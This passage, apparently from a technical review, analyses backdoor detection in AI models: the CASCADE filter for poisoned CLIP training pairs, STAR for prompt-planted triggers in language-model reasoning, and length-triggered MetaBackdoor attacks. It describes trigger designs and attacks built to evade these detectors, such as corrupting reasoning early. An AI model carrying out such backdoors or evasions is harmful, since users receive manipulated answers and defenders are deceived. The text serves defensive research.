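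IDEA added only about 10% to the time of a clean step, because most clean steps need just the distance. TeCo took 13 to 15 seconds on a step that normally takes 0.65 seconds. An attacker who knew about IDEA would have to keep both measurements in their normal range while still controlling the action. Kou and colleagues didn't test such an attack and claim no protection against it.

### Capping missed detections

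An image-text encoder such as CLIP maps images and captions to vectors, and learns to place matching pairs close together. It classifies an image by finding the nearest of several captions, so it has no fixed list of labels. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training images and replaces their captions with, for example, sentences about bananas. The trained encoder then places images with the trigger near captions about bananas.

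CASCADE, the filter in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, looks for these pairs in the training data. It needs the captions, so it can't screen live images as it stands. It reverses the usual test by assuming that a pair is poisoned and keeping it only if it can reject that assumption.

CASCADE uses a captioning model to estimate the caption vector each image should have, and measures how much worse the actual caption fits. It accepts pairs that fit well, presumes that the 100 worst are poisoned, and uses the captions of those 100 as references. For each undecided pair, it computes the caption's average dissimilarity to the reference captions. The p-value is (k + 1)/101, where k is the number of reference captions whose average dissimilarity to the other references is at least as high. CASCADE accepts the pair if the p-value is at most ε.

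With ε = 5%, this stage accepts a caption only when at most four of the 100 reference captions fit the group as badly or worse. If poisoned captions are exchangeable with the reference captions, it wrongly accepts 5/101 of them on average, or just under 5%, so its detection power is at least 95%.

CASCADE can limit missed detections because it has a sample presumed to be poisoned, which Xian and colleagues' defender lacks. Unlike that defender, it does not cap false positives. It may discard a genuine photograph of a banana with an accurate caption because the pair closely resembles the reference set.

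The guarantee has several weak points besides the selection of easy cases discussed earlier:

- It covers only undecided pairs. If the first stage accepts a poisoned pair, no later test examines it.
- It is an average over reference sets. With 100 captions and ε = 5%, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of sets, even under perfect exchangeability.
- CASCADE always presumes that 100 pairs are poisoned. In a clean dataset these would just be badly captioned images, and the second stage would throw out anything that resembled them.
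- The proof assumes exchangeable scores, but CASCADE compares each reference caption with the other 99 and each new caption with all 100. With so many captions the difference is probably small.

Accepting poisoned pairs in the first stage is also a problem in practice. When a model was trained on only the pairs accepted in that stage, the BadCLIP attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 0.3% after both stages. This drop is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, whose second stage adds pairs to the accepted set but does not remove any. Adding many clean pairs may have diluted the poisoned ones.

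Across nine attacks, with 0.5% of the training pairs poisoned, CASCADE reduced the average attack success rate from 80% to 0.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to flag 5.8% of clean pairs on average, and 15.4% for the BadCLIP attack.

An attacker who knew the method could choose a trigger that made the images resemble the target and write more varied captions. Against this attack, CASCADE had to flag 11.4% of clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. A reversed test should behave this way because more varied poisoned captions make the reference set more varied, so the miss rate can stay under its cap while false alarms increase.

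Someone screening live inputs could use a reversed test once an attack is known and a collection of its triggered inputs is available. The test would protect only against triggers like those in the collection.

### Triggers placed in the prompt

In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) study attacks that do not change the model's weights, so comparing the weights with the originals would not reveal them. The attacker controls part of the prompt, for example by selling a customised version of a commercial model, and adds an instruction, such as one to multiply the answer by 2.1 whenever a question contains "cf". The user then sees fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

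STAR looks at how strongly the prompt determines the reasoning. For each token rₜ that the model writes, it computes

sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(rₜ | earlier tokens).

Both probabilities come from the same model. The model has already computed one while writing the answer, and a single extra pass without the prompt gives the other for all tokens. STAR then keeps a running total,

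gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2),

starting after the first ten tokens, and flags the response if the total ever exceeds 8.5. If five tokens in a row have s values of 6, 5, 0, 5 and 3, the total goes 4, 7, 5, 8, 9 and raises an alarm at the fifth.

Without the subtraction and the resets to zero, the sum over a whole response would be log[P(reasoning | prompt)/P(reasoning)]. This log-likelihood ratio tests whether the model wrote the reasoning in response to this prompt or to no prompt, whereas the optimal detector would compare triggered inputs with clean ones.

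A prompt without a trigger also makes its own answer more likely. If a question mentions 21 trees, the number 21 is much more probable with the question than without it. When the model samples tokens from its own probabilities, the average sₜ is never negative, whatever the prompt. STAR subtracts 2 from each sₜ to offset this ordinary dependence, and works if a trigger adds much more. STAR might wrongly flag a chatbot that a company had legitimately told to end every answer with an odd reference code.

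Park and colleagues tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning questions. On two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama3 and Qwen3, the AUROC was at least 0.989 in all 30 combinations. It was less consistent elsewhere, falling to 0.75 in one test on Qwen3 32B. Ministral 8B appears only in a comparison of STAR's components, where the AUROC was about 0.75 on both sets of maths problems.

The threshold is STAR's weakest part. Park and colleagues set it to 8.5 for every model and task and assume the defender has no clean examples, so nothing caps the FPR. In one test on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.9997 and some threshold would have caught every attack at a 1% FPR. At the fixed threshold, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was only 0.61. They also report a balanced accuracy (the average of the power and the share of clean inputs passed)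 of 30% for that test. This must be an error, since no threshold could give less than about 50% on scores that separate attacks from clean inputs this well.

A defender with clean prompts could fix this by scoring each response by its highest total and applying the exact rule to those scores. Whole responses to separate prompts can be exchangeable, even though the tokens within a response depend heavily on one another. The calibration prompts would need to produce answers of realistic length, because a longer answer has more chances to cross the threshold.

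Park and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade STAR by corrupting the reasoning from its start, where the running total hasn't begun. They argue that evasion ruins the attack. Their results support this in some cases but not in others:

| Model and questions | Attack success, original | Attack success, evasive | AUROC | Power at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, StrategyQA | 86% | 84% | 1.00 | 100% |
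| Qwen3 8B, CSQA | 95% | 8% | 0.46 | 7% |
| Llama3.3 70B, StrategyQA | 99% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, StrategyQA | 97% | 100% | 0.81 | 25% |

The AUROC and power columns are for the evasive attack. On Llama3.3 70B, the attack still worked most of the time and STAR almost never detected it. On Qwen3 32B, it became slightly more successful and much harder to detect.

Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on backdoors in the weights too, but they haven't tested it. Models can memorise their poisoned training text, which is how the Microsoft scanner can extract it. This could be an obstacle for STAR, because the ratio would be smaller if memorisation made the malicious output fairly likely even without the prompt.

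### Length as a trigger

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack on language models triggered by the length of the input. The input need not contain the odd words or unlikely phrases that some detectors look for.

A trigger based on conversation length also complicates calibration, because any sufficiently long conversation activates it, whether or not an attacker wrote the conversation. If the calibration set includes long conversations, these triggered inputs can raise the threshold and hide the attack. If it excludes them, the false-positive cap no longer covers benign long conversations, because they come from a different distribution. A defender who suspects such a trigger can test for it by making the same request in conversations of different lengths and comparing the answers.
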